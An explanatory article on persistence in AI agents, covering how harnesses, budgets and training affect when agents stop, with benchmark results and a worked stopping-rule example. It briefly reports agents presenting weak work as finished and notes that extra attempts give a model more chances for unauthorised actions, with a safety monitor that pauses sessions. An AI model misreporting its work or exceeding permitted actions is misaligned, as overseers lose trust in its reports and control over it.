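# Persistence in frontier AI models: what it adds, what it risks and how it is measured before release

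## What is persistence in an AI model?

Persistence is an AI agent's tendency to keep working on a task after failed attempts, when it is free to stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a blocked step at which the company's earlier models stopped and returned to the user. A newer model, built for very long tasks, kept trying at the same step for an hour. Developers want persistence because hard problems are seldom solved on the first attempt. It also worries them because each further attempt is another chance for the model to do something nobody authorised.

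The definition is narrower than everyday usage. An agent that works for six hours without a setback has not shown persistence, and neither has one that continues only because the software around it prevents it from stopping. Persistence is a tendency, measured as a rate, so one long run is weak evidence of it, since the same model may stop early on the same task the next day. Envisioning's *Persistent Agent* (2026), a glossary entry from a technology research institute, describes an agent that refuses to give up even when the task appears impossible. That wording assumes too much, because continuing when further effort is useless is over-persistence, and how often a persistent model does this has to be measured.

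### Agents, harnesses and tokens

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers measure a model's work, and usually charge for it, by the token. To do anything besides produce text, the model needs tools, such as a command line or a browser. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines the resulting system, an agent built on a language model, as one that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

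The software that runs that loop is called the harness. It passes the model's commands to the tools, returns the results, supplies standing instructions (the system prompt), and may store notes or enforce limits. One such limit is the budget, the most tokens, turns, time or money that a run may use. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. This matters for persistence because a harness can cut a run short or prolong it.

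### One run, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that fails one of its tests. The harness gives the model the instruction and a first observation, such as a list of files. The model responds with an action, in this case a command to run the failing test. The command runs, and the harness returns the error message as a new observation. The model then reads everything so far and chooses its next action.

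The full sequence of observations and actions is called the trajectory. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma et al., 2026) defines it formally. At step t, the model draws an action aₜ based on the instruction and the history (o₀, a₀, …, oₜ), where each o is an observation. After n interactions, the trajectory is (o₀, a₀, …, aₙ₋₁, oₙ). Many evaluators also include the model's written reasoning. Persistence concerns how large n grows after the observations become unfavourable.

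In the example, the model edits a line and runs the test again. If the test passes, the run can end in success. Anthropic distinguishes the outcome, which is the final state of the environment, from what the agent writes about it. Here the outcome is whether the program works, even if the agent reports that it has repaired it.

If the test fails, the model can try something else or stop. A model that stops may admit failure, or it may hand in weak work as if the job were done. In *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 36 research and engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and xAI's Grok-4-20 often submitted after minimal exploration, with most of the time unused.

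The model can also ask for help, which pauses the run if a user is there to answer and effectively ends it if nobody is. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026), a test of agents in simulated workplaces, gave agents no tool for sending requests to colleagues. In one of its two conditions, the harness treated even waiting as a stop and sent the agent back to work.

If the model neither succeeds nor stops, the run ends when the budget runs out. Such a run gives only a lower bound on how long the model would have continued.

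Finally, the harness can end the run because it reaches its maximum number of steps, loses its connection to the model or crashes. When Xu and colleagues read all 302 runs that scored zero in their main comparison, they needed a separate category for such faults, which included server errors. A safety monitor can also intervene; OpenAI built one that pauses a session when the trajectory shows signs of crossing a limit. Endings like these provide very little evidence of how persistent the model is.

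The length of a run alone is a poor measure of persistence. A forty-step run may end because the model succeeded, abandoned the task or hit the run's limit, so an evaluator needs to record how the run ended and how much of the budget was left, along with the number of steps.

### Skill, budget, effort and time horizon

Skill is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A less skilled model that makes five attempts can finish more tasks than a more skilled one that makes only one, so a final score reflects both skill and persistence. Evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k separate runs succeeds. For pass@k, the evaluator chooses to repeat the task, and each run starts afresh, whereas a persistent model tries again on its own within a single run and can see its earlier failures.

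Skill and persistence are hard to separate in practice. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) includes a condition in which 15% of the agent's actions fail at random. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the failed action immediately in 71.8% of cases and eventually in 78.7%. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro returned to it in 58.6% and 59.4% of cases. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, never repeated it immediately. According to the paper, smaller models take a random timeout as proof that they chose the wrong action, and start exploring from scratch. They are still persisting with the task, though not with the method, and only persistence with the task counts under the definition used here. A low retry rate therefore should not be taken as a tendency to quit.

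The evaluator or user sets the budget, which is the most a model can use. The model's persistence affects how much of it the model does use. A model that stops after nine minutes does no more with a ten-hour budget than with a ten-minute one. A tight budget also hides differences in persistence, because every model that would have continued stops at the same point.

Two models can persist very differently at the same nominal reasoning effort, the setting that governs how many tokens a model spends thinking. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both ran at medium effort on a subset of SWE-bench Lite, a collection of faults from real software projects. Opus averaged 10.1 turns on the tasks it solved, compared with 7.1 for GPT-5.4. On the tasks they failed, Opus averaged 26.9 turns and GPT-5.4 averaged 10.4. The models therefore differed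 mostly in how long they continued on tasks they failed. However, "medium" may not mean the same thing at both companies, and the models did not necessarily fail on the same tasks. According to the paper, the data also do not show that the extra turns were productive.

High effort can also leave little time for persistence. In 9 of 12 runs on AutoLab's GPU programming tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro reached the time limit after fewer than ten actions because it had used the time on long chains of reasoning. Those runs would rank among the most persistent in the benchmark if persistence were measured by token count, even though the model made hardly any attempts.

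A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may need only twenty minutes for one. Persistence can raise the horizon because long tasks involve more setbacks at which a model might stop. Skill raises it too, and the horizon alone does not show how much each contributed.

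### Other uses of the word

Much of the literature on agents uses "persistence" to mean memory, the information a system keeps from one session or task to the next. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), for example, compares agents that carry their state from task to task with agents that start each task without it. It reports that carrying state helped all five agents reach good solutions sooner on average, but did not consistently improve the final result. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes five senses of persistence, none of which concerns what an agent does after a failure. They include conversations that retain their context, jobs that can pause and resume, and credentials that remain valid after the original exchange.

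In computer security, persistence means an intruder's access to a machine that survives a restart or a changed password. This is worth distinguishing from persistence as sustained effort because one incident can involve both. An agent could gain lasting access on its first attempt, without any sustained effort. A very persistent agent could also spend a week on a proof without ever accessing another machine.

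### Where persistence comes from

Training is one source of persistence. Zou and colleagues took Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, and trained it further on 2,852 long trajectories from a stronger model, averaging 52.8 interactions each. They then gave the original and retrained models 12 hours each on several research tasks. In the case they describe most fully, the models had to merge three-dimensional scans from several viewpoints into one scene. The original model devised its own measure of quality, scored well on it and stopped after 12.1 minutes. The retrained model kept experimenting, developed a check that exposed gaps in its coverage of the scene, and ended with a hidden score 27.03% above the original's.

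This case study supports the claim that training on long trajectories can change when a model stops, but it doesn't cleanly separate persistence from other abilities. The same training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of command-line work, from 41.6% to 55.8%, so skill improved too. The original model stopped because it mistook its result for a success, which poor checking explains at least as well as low persistence does.

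Prompts and harnesses can produce a similar effect without changing the model. Lee and colleagues ran 12 open models on the same tasks under two conditions. In the plain condition, the run ended when the agent stopped. In the other, the system prompt kept its standard instructions to finish the job, the user's message ended with an instruction not to stop until the work was fully done, and the harness sent a message to keep going after each premature stop, up to six times. The median number of tool calls per run rose from 22 to 41, and the median output rose from 5,700 tokens to 16,000.

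Some of that increase is not persistence in the strict sense. If a model stops six times and resumes each time because the harness prompts it to, the model was ready to stop and the harness kept the run going. From outside, though, the run may look just like one in which the model never stopped, and it may do the same good or harm. Lee and colleagues tested no models trained for long runs, so their results don't show how much such prompting would add to a model that already tends to continue.

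In a second comparison, from AutoLab, Xu and colleagues ran four models on 25 of the benchmark's tasks in different harnesses. One harness had a system prompt instructing the agent to keep optimising and not to submit at the first passing result. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, averaged 0.64 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in that harness at $2.05 per run, and 0.21 in a lightweight harness at $0.40 per run. GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower in the harness with this prompt than in the benchmark's default one. The harnesses differ in more than their prompts, so these gaps do not measure persistence alone. Still, the fivefold difference in cost suggests that Kimi worked a good deal longer in the harness with the prompt than in the lightweight one.

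Persistence depends partly on the model and partly on the whole system. Different models in the same harness stop at different points, and so does the same model in different harnesses. This complicates pre-release evaluation, in which a developer or an outside body tests what a model can do and how safely it behaves before general release. Developers publish the main results in a model card, which some call a system card. They choose the harnesses and budgets for their tests, but customers write their own prompts and may build loops that restart the model whenever it stops. OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that evaluations should match the length of the trajectories in real use. Any report of a persistence measurement should state the harness, prompts and budget, because readers otherwise cannot tell whether the behaviour would carry over to other software.

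## How much does persistence add to what a model can do?

Persistence helps most on tasks where an agent can measure the effect of each change it makes. On one large set of such tasks, extending runs from two hours to twelve raised the average scores of recent models by about a third, with most of the gain in the first few extra hours. On a small set of open-ended research tasks, doubling the time did not improve results. Nearly all of this evidence is about time spent working, which depends only partly on the model's own persistence.

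### Longer runs and better results

Xu and colleagues make the strongest claim for persistence, based on AutoLab, a set of 36 tasks. Each task gives the agent a program or training procedure that works poorly, and the agent has to improve it within a time limit. Fifteen tasks involve speeding up ordinary software, and four involve speeding up programs for graphics processors. Ten are puzzles that depend on one key idea, and seven involve training or running AI models. Seventeen models attempted every task three times.

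On the speed tasks, a solution x receives the score

s(x) = ½ · log(m_B / m(x)) / log(m_B / m_R),

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. Here m(x) is the solution's running time, m_B is the running time of the program the agent starts with, and m_R is that of a reference solution written by a person. Matching the reference earns 0.5. Because the scale is logarithmic, halving the running time earns the same credit whether it is the agent's first improvement or its tenth. That suits a user who wants the fastest possible program, but it also favours agents that keep going after they have a decent answer.

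Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.68 across all tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 0.50. No other model averaged more than 0.60, even counting only its best of three runs on each task.

AutoLab doesn't test persistence separately. Xu and colleagues plotted each model's average score against its number of steps and hours of work, and scores rose with both. Opus took far more steps than most models. GPT-5.4 and Grok-4-20 worked for much less time and finished in the lower half of the ranking. The researchers conclude from these plots and from reading the trajectories that repeated measuring and editing predicts the final score better than the quality of the first attempt does.

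In one task, for example, the agent had to speed up attention, a central calculation in language models, starting from a program that took 750 milliseconds. The reference solution took 100 milliseconds. In its best run, Opus edited and measured the program 44 times in about 40 minutes and reached 18 milliseconds, a score of about 0.93 on the formula above. Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 reached 50 to 80 milliseconds and then stopped improving. Grok-4-20 ran the evaluation script once and then quit.

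The general conclusion is less well supported than the example. The paper gives no correlation coefficient and no scores for first attempts, so readers cannot compare the two predictors. The causation may also be reversed, since a skilled model may take more steps because it keeps finding changes that work. Gemini came second with a median of 12 steps per run, compared with 57 for Opus, so its rank must depend more on the quality of its steps than on their number.

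Xu and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's low average, 0.36, mainly to stopping early. That is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 scored 0.03 lower in the harness with the instruction to keep optimising than in the default one. It did best, at 0.50, in the lightweight harness. Two smaller models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo-V2.5, gained 0.13 and 0.20 in the harness with the instruction. The researchers suggest that trial and error lets weaker models reach what a stronger one finds in a single pass. If so, persistence adds least when the first attempt is already good.

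### How the weaker runs failed

Models did badly on AutoLab by running out of time as well as by quitting early. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Tencent's Hunyuan 3 Preview and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus often worked until time ran out without submitting anything. In some of these runs the model made many rounds of edits, while in others it spent the time reasoning, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did on the GPU tasks. Kimi K2.6 ran out of time in all three of its runs on a puzzle about arranging instructions for a simulated processor, after taking between 2 and 11 steps in each.

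When sorting the zero scores, Xu and colleagues used one category, "capability gap", both for wrong solutions and for runs in which the agent gave up early without improving on the starting program. It is therefore hard to say how many of them came from quitting.

Some agents also failed to submit their best work. On the attention task, DeepSeek V4 Pro ran out of time with a submission slower than the best version it had written. Qwen 3.6 Plus discarded a better version than the one it submitted because it wrongly concluded that the better version broke the rules. Working longer raises the final score only if the agent keeps track of its best version and the time left.

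### What extra hours buy

AutoLab compares different models, so it doesn't show what the same model would have scored with less time. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, measures this on 134 tasks, including scientific analysis, software engineering, theorem proving and games. Human experts needed an average of 57.2 hours for each task. Agents work for 12 hours, and at any time they can run their own tests or submit work to a hidden judge that returns a score or a diagnosis. The harness also scores the work at regular intervals without showing the agent the result.

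Five models had three runs on each task. The table gives their average scores, out of 100, at four points in the run.

| Hours | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 29.7 | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 46.3 | 38.0 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 37.4 | 31.0 |

Extending the time from two hours to 12 raised the score by about a third for four of the models and by 44% for GLM-5.1. Opus gained 12.3 points after the second hour, with more than half of that gain coming by the fourth hour and only 0.4 points in the last two. The extra time did not make up for large differences in skill. GPT-5.4 needed all 12 hours to match Opus's two-hour score, and DeepSeek V4 Pro never reached it.

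These figures record the best score so far, which cannot fall. A model that damages its own work in the tenth hour gets the same curve as one that stops in the ninth, so the table cannot show whether a model kept working too long.

The averages follow a regular curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S(t) is the score after t hours, S_max is the ceiling the model approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half that ceiling, and β sets how steeply the score climbs. Rearranging the formula gives S / (S_max − S) = (t / t_mid)^β, so each doubling of the time multiplies the ratio of points won to points still available by 2^β. Near the ceiling, doubling the time adds very little to the score because few points are left.

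The curve fits all five models closely (R² of at least 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit). When fitted to the first 6.5 hours alone, it predicted the remaining hours with a typical error of less than one point. The same form also fitted runs extended to 28 and 72 hours, which covered fewer tasks and models.

*EdgeBench* includes a theory of the curve's shape, in which a task has many parts and finishing one helps the agent finish others. If x is the share of the attainable score already won, the rate of progress depends on both what is done and what remains: dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x). Solving this equation gives the curve. The theory uses the logarithm of time because it assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount the agent has to search.

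The good fit is weak evidence for that mechanism, because other S-shaped curves fit nearly as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points compared with 0.390. The pattern also holds only for averages over many tasks. Single runs have long plateaus and sudden jumps, so the formula can be used to forecast a benchmark score but not whether one stuck agent is about to succeed. The same caution applies to the budget curves that evaluators draw for cyber tasks.

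### Trying again with a record of the failures

A longer run also gives an agent more chances to get lucky. To separate luck from learning, the ByteDance researchers compared two ways of running Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. It either worked continuously for 12 hours or made six separate two-hour attempts, each starting from nothing, with only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1.

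This is the cleanest comparison available, because the model, the tasks and the total time are the same in both conditions. The 6.9 points come from the files, earlier results and judge's feedback that the agent carried forward, so it matters whether a model continues after a failure or has to start again. They don't measure the model's tendency to continue, because the experimenters set the length of the attempts.

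Performance also depends on the model's context window, which limits how much of its own history it can read at once. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher with a million-token window than with a 200,000-token window after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after twelve. In the main comparison, Opus mostly had the larger window, while the other models had windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. Some of its 2.9-point lead over GPT-5.5 may therefore come from the larger window.

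Newer models improve more in the same amount of time. *EdgeBench* compares models on 18 tasks where their first attempts all scored about 7 points. Over the next two hours, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gained about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025. The newer models did not consistently submit more often, but a larger share of their submissions beat their previous best. The result fits Xu and colleagues' claim that later work matters more than the first attempt, though these tasks were chosen because the first attempts scored alike.

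Most attempts fail even in a productive run. GPT-5.5 spent 12 hours reconstructing the published analysis of the first gravitational wave ever detected. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 of its 224 submissions raised that score by at least a tenth of a point. The largest jump came after general edits had stopped helping. The judge's separate scores for each part of the analysis showed that the weakest part was the speed and separation of the two black holes. Within an hour, 17 submissions aimed at that part raised its score from 64.2 to 89.0. The harness could resume the agent automatically, so the run is weak evidence of GPT-5.5's own persistence.

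### The unit distance problem

One well-known result that people link to persistence concerns a problem in mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

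In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. The company describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. For infinitely many values of n, the proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. The best known upper limit is still about n^(4/3), so the exact answer remains open.

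The proof is well supported. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians, presents a simplified version that the nine verified themselves. OpenAI solicited the paper, but any specialist can check the argument. According to Quanta Magazine, human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

How much persistence contributed to the proof is a separate question. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, argues in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that AI systems "can play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians". The magazine adds that few people would have followed such a tedious route without some hint of success. Persistence is therefore a plausible explanation, but breadth of knowledge is a rival one, because the proof applies algebraic number theory to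 an elementary geometry question, and few people who work in one field know the other equally well.

Public evidence is not enough to determine how much persistence adds. Alon and colleagues state in a footnote that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", after which people used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition. The model may have abandoned dozens of approaches within that single chain of reasoning, or very few. Outsiders cannot count them because, according to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI released a rewritten summary of the reasoning and kept the original output private.

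Reported results are also selective. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that developers announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and the computing cost. OpenAI did test the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and after verifying the proof it studied how often its models solve this problem with different amounts of computation. That study concerns the value of a larger computing budget, but it doesn't test whether a model that is free to stop would use one.

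### When more time added nothing

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) found a limit to what extra time can do. They chose five machine-learning papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025, removed each paper's own method from its code, and asked agents to invent one that beat the older methods. Their main agent used GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It beat the strongest older method in 1 of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the paper's own method.

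The researchers then resumed the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10. The results did not improve. Most runs stayed at the level they had reached, and the agent spent the added time on retries. There was room to improve, since on four of the five tasks no run had beaten the strongest older method. Progress in the original runs had also usually flattened after about nine hours.

The agent struggled partly because it kept trying the same thing. On a task about teaching a model new categories without making it forget old ones, more than 20 runs all produced variations on one approach under different names. Even when Garikaparthi and colleagues described the core idea of the withheld method to the agent, the runs it completed still fell short of the older methods. They conclude that carrying out an idea was a bigger obstacle than finding one.

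The added-budget test covers five resumed runs of one model, which is a small basis for a general rule. Runs of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex showed a similar gap between the best and typical results, but they had 24 hours and $20 from the start, so they do not isolate the effect of the second 12 hours.

Newer models may well do better with the extra time. GPT-5's generation is at the low end of EdgeBench's eightfold increase, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were still improving slightly on that benchmark at 12 hours. But the tasks differ, and improvement on one set does not guarantee improvement on the other. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on long AI research and development tasks published in August, still reports unstable performance and uneven reuse of experience.

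### Why effort pays on some tasks

How often the models got feedback probably explains much of the difference. On the attention task, Opus measured a new running time about once a minute. GPT-5.5 submitted its gravitational-wave analysis about once every three minutes. In ResearchGym, GPT-5 made an average of 8.4 attempts at a task's main problem per run, and the first came after 99 minutes. At that pace, twelve more hours would give the model few new results to learn from.

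The agent must also use the feedback it gets. In one ResearchGym run, GPT-5 had to build a generator of artificial training data. The log recorded at every checkpoint that the generator had produced nothing, but the agent continued. It scored 71, while the published method scores 4,101. In the same task, it sent more than 55 messages to monitor a training job that had stalled. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* describes milder versions of this. Weaker agents trusted their own rough tests too much, made several unrelated changes at once, or kept exploring a direction after the judge's feedback had ruled it out. Stronger agents saved their best version, changed one thing at a time and undid changes that failed.

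Mathematics fits this account if checking one's own reasoning counts as feedback. A model working on a proof gets no running times or test results, but it can check each step for flaws and use what it finds to decide which approach to drop.

Fast feedback is at most part of the explanation. AutoLab's seven tasks on training and running AI models also involve slow experiments, yet Opus 4.6 averaged 0.63 on them, close to its 0.67 on ordinary software. ResearchGym and EdgeBench used different models and different tasks, so comparing their results cannot separate the effect of poor feedback from the effect of a model using feedback poorly. Testing one model on the same task with immediate, delayed and partial feedback would separate the two.

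## Can models tell when further effort is useless?

Models can tell only to some extent when further effort is useless. They usually recognise a useless result when they get one, but they are poor at predicting that a whole run will fail. Most tested models also keep going when their own judgments favour stopping. The most detailed experiments used small open models. Tests of frontier models, the most capable ones from the large developers, have mostly given similar results, but on short tasks.

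### The stopping problem

An agent should try again as long as the expected gain from another attempt outweighs the tokens and time it would use and any harm it might do, such as breaking work that was already good. The expected gain is the chance of success multiplied by the value of success. The agent has to estimate that chance, and it should lower its estimate after each failure.

Suppose a successful repair to a program is worth $20 and each attempt costs $2. The agent initially estimates an 80% chance that the task is solvable with its tools. If it is, each attempt has a 30% chance of working; otherwise, every attempt fails. The first attempt therefore has a 24% chance of success (0.8 × 0.3) and an expected gain of $4.80 before subtracting its $2 cost.

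If that attempt fails, Bayes' rule gives the new belief that the task is solvable:

(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.56 / 0.76 ≈ 0.74

The numerator is the chance that the task is solvable and the attempt fails anyway, and the denominator is the total chance of a failure. Repeating the calculation after every failure gives these figures:

| Failures so far | Belief that the task is solvable | Chance that the next attempt works | Expected gain |
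|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 24% | $4.80 |
| 1 | 74% | 22% | $4.42 |
| 2 | 66% | 20% | $3.97 |
| 4 | 49% | 15% | $2.94 |
| 5 | 40% | 12% | $2.41 |
| 6 | 32% | 10% | $1.92 |

The agent should make a sixth attempt and stop if that fails too. Its estimate of the chance that the task is solvable will then still be about one in three, so stopping can be right even when the task may still be solvable.

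An agent that never revised its belief would expect $4.80 from every attempt and would continue until the budget ran out. A more skilled model has reason to give up sooner on a task it keeps failing, because each failure is stronger evidence that the task can't be done. If each attempt at a solvable task had a 60% chance of working, the agent should stop after four failed attempts.

The example assumes that all attempts are equally good and independent. When they aren't, the number of failures is not enough to tell whether further effort is useless. If an agent learns from its failures, as Opus 4.8 did in EdgeBench's continuous runs, it may have a better chance on its tenth attempt than on its first. Its chance is worse if it keeps trying one idea under different names, as GPT-5 did in ResearchGym, and its failures are then little evidence about the ideas it hasn't tried.

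### Predicting that a run will fail

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut offered models a series of small programming contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. The models accepted or declined contracts roughly rationally given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so their decisions were poor. In another experiment, ten models worked on 499 repairs to real software and estimated their chances of success after every tool call. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked.

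*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice during a run that they are going to fail. The four tasks were Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), answering questions that require several searches, repairing software from SWE-bench, and managing a simulated warehouse over 24 weeks. The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B, a large open model. Each model completed 64 runs on SWE-bench and 128 on each of the other tasks.

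The researchers recorded each run, then replayed it to the same model one turn at a time. At every turn, the model either estimated how much more budget it needed or declared the task impossible. In runs that failed, the models still rated the task feasible over 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. That rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Some of those answers were reasonable when the models gave them. Lin and colleagues count "feasible" as wrong whenever the run later fails, but an agent with a 70% chance of success should call the task feasible, even though it will fail 30% of the time. The answers were also somewhat informative, since on runs that succeeded, the models declared the task impossible at only 2.2% to 6.6% of turns.

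To estimate the waste, Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had ended the first time the model declared the task impossible. This rule would have saved 28% (Opus 4.7) to 64% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings were largest on the warehouse and software tasks and close to zero on the search questions, where most runs ended without such a declaration. For Opus 4.7, the rule would have stopped only 62 of 169 failed runs.

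These are estimates from replays. The agents didn't have to judge feasibility while they worked, so the test doesn't show whether making that judgment would have led them to stop. Most of the runs were also short, which makes them very different from 12 hours of work. Opus averaged 12 turns on SWE-bench and fewer than two on the search questions.

Models that solved more tasks were only somewhat better at judging feasibility (the correlation was about 0.35). Training can help, at least on one task. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, predicted feasibility correctly on 25.5% of Sokoban examples before training and about 90% afterwards. But trained estimators kept only 17% to 36% of their score when the researchers moved them between Sokoban and the search questions, so most of what they had learned was specific to the task.

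Falling confidence is also a poor sign that further effort is useless. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 difficult software tasks. A separate agent built on the same model read each run at the quarter, halfway and three-quarter points and estimated its chance of success. Opus's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, but it fell about as much on successful runs as on failed ones, so stopping when confidence dropped would have ended both about equally often. Gemini did slightly better. Given one successful and one failed run, its halfway estimate was higher for the successful one 64% of the time.

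A run can fail because the task is too hard for the model or because that particular attempt has gone wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes agents trained to match their stated confidence to the final outcome. They learned to recognise from the first step which tasks they would fail, but were worse at distinguishing a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task.

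This limits what an agent can gain by abandoning an attempt and starting again, which helps only if a new attempt is more likely to succeed than the current one. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) describes a test with a limit of 75,000 tokens in which a learned stopping rule beat random restarts by at most 1.98 percentage points. The whole gain came from choosing which tasks to stop on, and none of it from identifying bad attempts.

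### Recognising a useless result and searching again

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents act on a judgment that is easy to get right. Agents answered questions that required facts from two encyclopaedia articles, using a search tool that the researchers could break. When broken, the tool returned a paragraph meant for a different question. Sometimes it stayed broken, and sometimes it recovered after one to three failures, so giving up on it after the first bad result was also a mistake. Each agent could take up to eight actions, including giving its answer. After each result, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, so the agent itself never saw that question.

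The copies called a broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one. When the harness made it answer from memory at that point, it got 114 right.

An agent might also stop simply because time has passed. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions at the same step. An agent that weighs its evidence should stop more often when every result so far has been useless than when an earlier one was useful. None of the four open models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, did this unaided. The researchers then tried several remedies, mostly on the three smallest:

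- **Permission to answer from memory.** Two models barely changed. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, but regardless of the evidence. When the tool was going to recover after three failures, it answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions.
- **A stated budget.** The prompt gave the limit of eight actions, showed a countdown and warned that unanswered questions counted as wrong. The small models then gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last action when the tool stayed broken. When the researchers doubled the budget, the answers moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Tool calls roughly doubled, with no gain in success.
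- **A stated rule.** The prompt told agents to stop after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed this partly, and the other two answered early whatever they had found.
- **A price for each call.** At a cost of 0.05 points per call, against 1 point for a correct answer, the small models still waited for the deadline.
- **A running count.** Showing agents how many results in a row they had judged useless did not make them stop on that count.
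- **A backup tool.** Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched to a working search tool after the first useless result. By the fourth action, Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions.
- **An enforced rule.** After five useless results in a row, the harness allowed the agent only to answer. Average success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Haiku.

When calls are free, stopping late wastes calls but does not necessarily lower the score. Stating the budget raised Qwen2.5-7B's average success from 19% to 33%, because the model otherwise tended to answer too early. Under the enforced rule, its average success was 24%. That rule lowered Qwen3-8B's success by 21 points when the tool recovered only after five failures, because the agent gave up just before the tool started working.

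These results seem to conflict with the rational decisions that Barkan and colleagues observed. One possible reason is that their models had to accept or decline a contract before starting work, whereas an agent that is already searching can continue by default. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents in the running-count test also had to choose between continuing and answering.

Zhang and colleagues ran fewer tests on frontier models. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help. It answered 69 of 100 questions on which the tool stayed broken. Unaided, it still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule took effect in a separate run. Larger models may be better at this, but one model and 100 questions are too few to establish a trend.

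### Training that makes agents persist too little or too much

In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained four versions of Qwen3-8B on about 59,400 recordings of a stronger model doing command-line work. They cut the recordings off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. A model trained on shorter recordings learns less about what the stronger model does after something goes wrong. Each version then attempted every task in Terminal-Bench 1.0 eight times.

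| | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, all tasks | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Repairing an old Fortran build | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Web scraping task | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Vim text editor task | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Dang and colleagues conclude that the 4K version persists too little, the 12K version persists productively and the 16K version persists too much. Longer training helped on the Fortran task, because the build has to fail before the agent can repair it. The 16K version succeeded at this task far more often than the 8K version, and its runs were slightly shorter.

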